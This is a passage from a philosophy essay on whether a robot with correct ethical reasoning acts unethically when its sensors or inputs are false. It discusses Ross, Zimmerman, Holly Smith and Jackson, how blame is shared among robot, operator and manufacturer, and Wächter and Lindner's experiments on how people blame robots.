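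Briggs evidently judges whether an act is unethical by the facts rather than by the agent's beliefs. He writes that robots should "ensure ethically acceptable outcomes". He also describes a user's mistake in forgetting which tower was which as "unintended unethical behavior", although her order was presumably right given what she believed. A robot that mistakes red for green behaves unethically in the same sense.

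His conclusion follows in this sense, as the first row shows, and it also follows if "unethical" means wrong relative to the evidence. In the second row, the reasoner correctly approved an act based on the description it received, but the interface had left out evidence that should have stopped the robot.

The conclusion does not follow if "unethical" means wrong relative to beliefs. Let d be the description that the reasoner receives, and s_d the situation the robot would be in if d were true and complete. A correct reasoner gives the right verdict for that situation:

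R(d) = V(s_d).

So if d contains everything relevant that the robot believes, and the robot does what the reasoner permits, it acts rightly relative to its beliefs, even if some of those beliefs are false.

A proof by model checking that a reasoner always picks the best option it is given therefore shows, at most, that the robot acts rightly relative to its beliefs, and it may not show even that. If the robot's navigation software has stored the tower as red and its camera software sends "green" to the reasoner, it is unclear what the robot as a whole believes, and a proof about the reasoner doesn't settle this. The language models that left a metal spoon in the microwave could usually identify such dangers when asked. They may also have failed to act rightly relative to their beliefs, because they had the relevant information and did not use it.

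Prichard would go further and say that even success in moving is not part of a person's duty. He argues that people can only be obliged to set themselves to do something, because anyone might have become paralysed since last moving a hand. By that standard, a robot that heads for the green tower but skids into the red one has done everything required of it. Zimmerman replies that people lack complete control over anything, even over whether they manage to try, so incomplete control can't exempt results from duty. Whoever is right, people who live with robots have good reason to care whether a robot does what it sets out to do.

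### Is it only an engineering problem?

An engineer could object that a robot acting on false information has made a factual mistake, not a moral one. Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug because the factory mislabelled the bottle. Her values were sound, and she did what a good nurse would do given the label, so training in ethics would not have prevented the error. Better ethics wouldn't help the robot either, because we have assumed that its ethics are already perfect. If its behaviour still counts as an ethical failure, then so does dropping a vase because of a loose bolt in its arm, and machine ethics would have to cover every kind of malfunction.

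This objection relies on Ross's distinction between two mistakes an agent can make. The agent may be wrong about the circumstances, which is a non-moral question, or about which act would suit them, which is a moral one. The objection seems right that engineers should repair the camera. It is less convincing as an argument that the whole gap between correct ethical reasoning and ethical action is an engineering problem, and there are three replies to it.

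The simplest argument that acting on false information is unethical is that the robot wronged the tower's owner whatever it believed, because she had a right that nobody knock down her tower. This fits the way many people think about rights. Zimmerman quotes Phillip Montague's example of a diary, whose writer's right is violated only if someone actually reveals the contents, not if someone merely makes it probable that they will come out.

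Zimmerman disagrees. He describes a doctor hurrying to a patient who can take one of three roads. Road A takes 30 minutes. One of roads B and C takes 25 minutes and the other takes two hours, but the doctor doesn't know which is which. Suppose she tosses a coin between B and C and happens to get the fast road. The patient benefits, but he would have good reason to be angry if he learned of the gamble, and Zimmerman thinks she has wronged him. On this view, people have a right that others act in the way that offers the best prospect of giving them what they are owed. Someone who does this satisfies the right, even if the result is bad.

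If Zimmerman is correct, the robot under the undetectable lamp did not violate the owner's rights, though it harmed her interests. The reply therefore succeeds only if a view like Montague's is correct. But this does little to help the objection, because the owner is harmed on either view, and protecting people's interests is a large part of why anyone wants robots to behave ethically.

### When the robot should have looked again

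The second reply is that people are sometimes to blame for their ignorance. Jill would have a poor excuse for prescribing the fatal drug if she could have identified it from a leaflet on her desk. Holly Smith's paper *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) divides such cases into two acts. In the first, which she calls the "benighting" act, someone fails to find out something they should have known or makes it harder to find out. In the second, they do wrong because of that ignorance. This leaves open whether they are to blame for both acts or only for the first.

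Ross similarly says that if we blame people directly for anything when they do what they mistakenly believe to be their duty, it is for earlier acts that dulled their sense of what is objectively right. Zimmerman likewise says that the doctor may have had a duty to find out about the roads before she set out, but that if she is at the fork and still doesn't know, she ought to take road A.

A robot's earlier failure can likewise be separated from its later decision, provided that the robot keeps a record. Suppose its self-test showed this morning that the colour sensor was drifting, and the software postponed the recalibration. At noon the sensor reads a red tower as green, and the robot follows its order and knocks the tower down. If nothing prompts the software to check the test result, obeying may be right relative to the evidence it has at noon. The failure was postponing the recalibration,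 and an investigator who examined only the final decision would not find it.

This depends on what evidence counts as available to a robot, which is harder to say than for a doctor. Zimmerman calls the general question very important and leaves it open. In the San Francisco accident, one of the car's cameras had the woman's legs in view, but the software never recognised a person. If raw images count as available evidence, almost any mistake that a better program could have avoided is wrong relative to the evidence. If only the software's conclusions count, hardly any of these mistakes are, and "wrong relative to the evidence" comes to mean almost the same as "wrong relative to the robot's beliefs". A reasonable middle position might count whatever the robot could have worked out with its existing software in the time it had. That would include an unread map but not a face that its classifier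 can't recognise.

Even if looking again is just another function to program, as an engineer might reply, somebody has to decide when the robot should do it, and this leads to the third reply. Ross says that people should act only when time is running out or further thought would not improve their judgement. Taken literally, this would keep a robot looking at a soda-can tower for far too long. How long it should look must depend on what is at stake.

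Jackson's example can be extended to show this. Suppose Jill can order tests that make her more confident that B is the cure. If p is her probability that it is, prescribing B has a higher expected value than prescribing A when

100p − 100(1 − p) > 90,

that is, when p is above 95%. But −100 seems much too mild a value for killing someone with a skin complaint. With −10,000 instead, p would have to be above about 99.9%. A laboratory can tell Jill how confident a test entitles her to be. It can't tell her how confident she needs to be, because that depends on how bad John's death is compared with a rash that doesn't quite go away.

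A robot's designers make the same kind of judgement when they set the threshold at which it asks the operator before acting, or decide how long a car may wait before it brakes. Even leaving such a threshold at its factory setting means accepting some risk to other people. Deciding how reliable a reading of a tower's colour must be before the robot acts on it is therefore partly an ethical decision, although reading the colour can be purely an engineering problem. This reply seems the best of the three because it doesn't require the robot to be blameworthy or the owner to have been wronged.

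### Who is answerable

Many people doubt that a robot can deserve blame. If it can't, somebody else may still be answerable for what it did on false information. The evidence-based sense of rightness is useful here because different people have different evidence. Zimmerman notes that someone who knew about the roadworks ought to take a different road from the doctor who didn't. The robot's evidence may have favoured obeying, while the manufacturer had test results showing that yellow light confuses the camera. If the manufacturer sold the robot without a warning, it acted wrongly relative to its own evidence, even though the robot acted rightly relative to the robot's.

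The same test applies to anyone else who contributed to the false input. A clerk who knew about a sale and forgot to record it had evidence that the robot lacked, and so did an operator who lied about one. Briggs suggests that after a violation, a robot could use a computational model of blame to determine whether its operator was at fault, and trust him less if he was. In some cases, everyone may have acted well on the evidence they had. If a lamp fails in a way that nobody could have predicted and the tower falls, nobody is to blame, though there is still harm to repair.

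Experiments on how people actually blame robots provide only indirect evidence about faulty inputs. Wächter and Lindner (2018), in *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots*, had 30 students aged 19 to 32 talk with Immanuel, a robotic head that a hidden experimenter controlled. Immanuel described four dilemmas that other robots had faced:

- whether to lie to an elderly man to make him exercise
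- whether to divert a runaway train in a coal mine, killing one miner to save four
- whether to return 10 euros that a cashier had handed over by mistake or give them to an orphanage
- whether to let a child watch a film that the parent had forbidden.

Each participant heard that the robots had taken the proposed action in two of the dilemmas but not in the other two, then rated how much blame each robot deserved on an 11-point scale. Robots whose decisions fitted utilitarianism received the most blame across several of the dilemmas, most significantly in the everyday ones. The researchers call the study exploratory, and its sample of 30 people is small. The study tested reactions to the robots' values rather than to their information. In all four stories the robot has its facts right, and only the cashier makes a factual mistake.

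In one earlier experiment that Wächter and Lindner review, people doing a cooperative manufacturing task with a robot blamed it more, and themselves and their human teammates less, when it was more autonomous. If this holds more widely, a robot that acts on bad data may draw blame away from the people who could have corrected the data. In another experiment they review, a robot explained its decision in a trolley dilemma. Participants who didn't already know the dilemma blamed the robot more when it sounded uncertain than when it sounded sure. If people reacted the same way to a robot that admitted doubts about its inputs, designers would have an incentive to make robots hide such doubts, even though robots that admit them are often safer. But this robot was uncertain about its decision, and people may react differently to one that says it can't see a label clearly.

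None of these experiments, as Wächter and Lindner describe them, compared a robot that acted on a false belief with one that knew the truth. Researchers could test this directly by telling three groups of people about the same destroyed tower. One group would hear that the robot knew whose tower it was, another that an undetectable fault in the lamp had misled it, and the third that it had skipped a check that would have revealed the fault. If people blamed the robot equally in all three cases, they would apparently be judging it by the facts. If they excused both mistaken robots, they would be judging by the robot's beliefs, and if they excused only the one that could not have known, by the evidence available to it. Participants could also divide the blame among the robot, its operator and its manufacturer, which would show whether they blame a skipped check on the people who decided that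 the robot could skip it.
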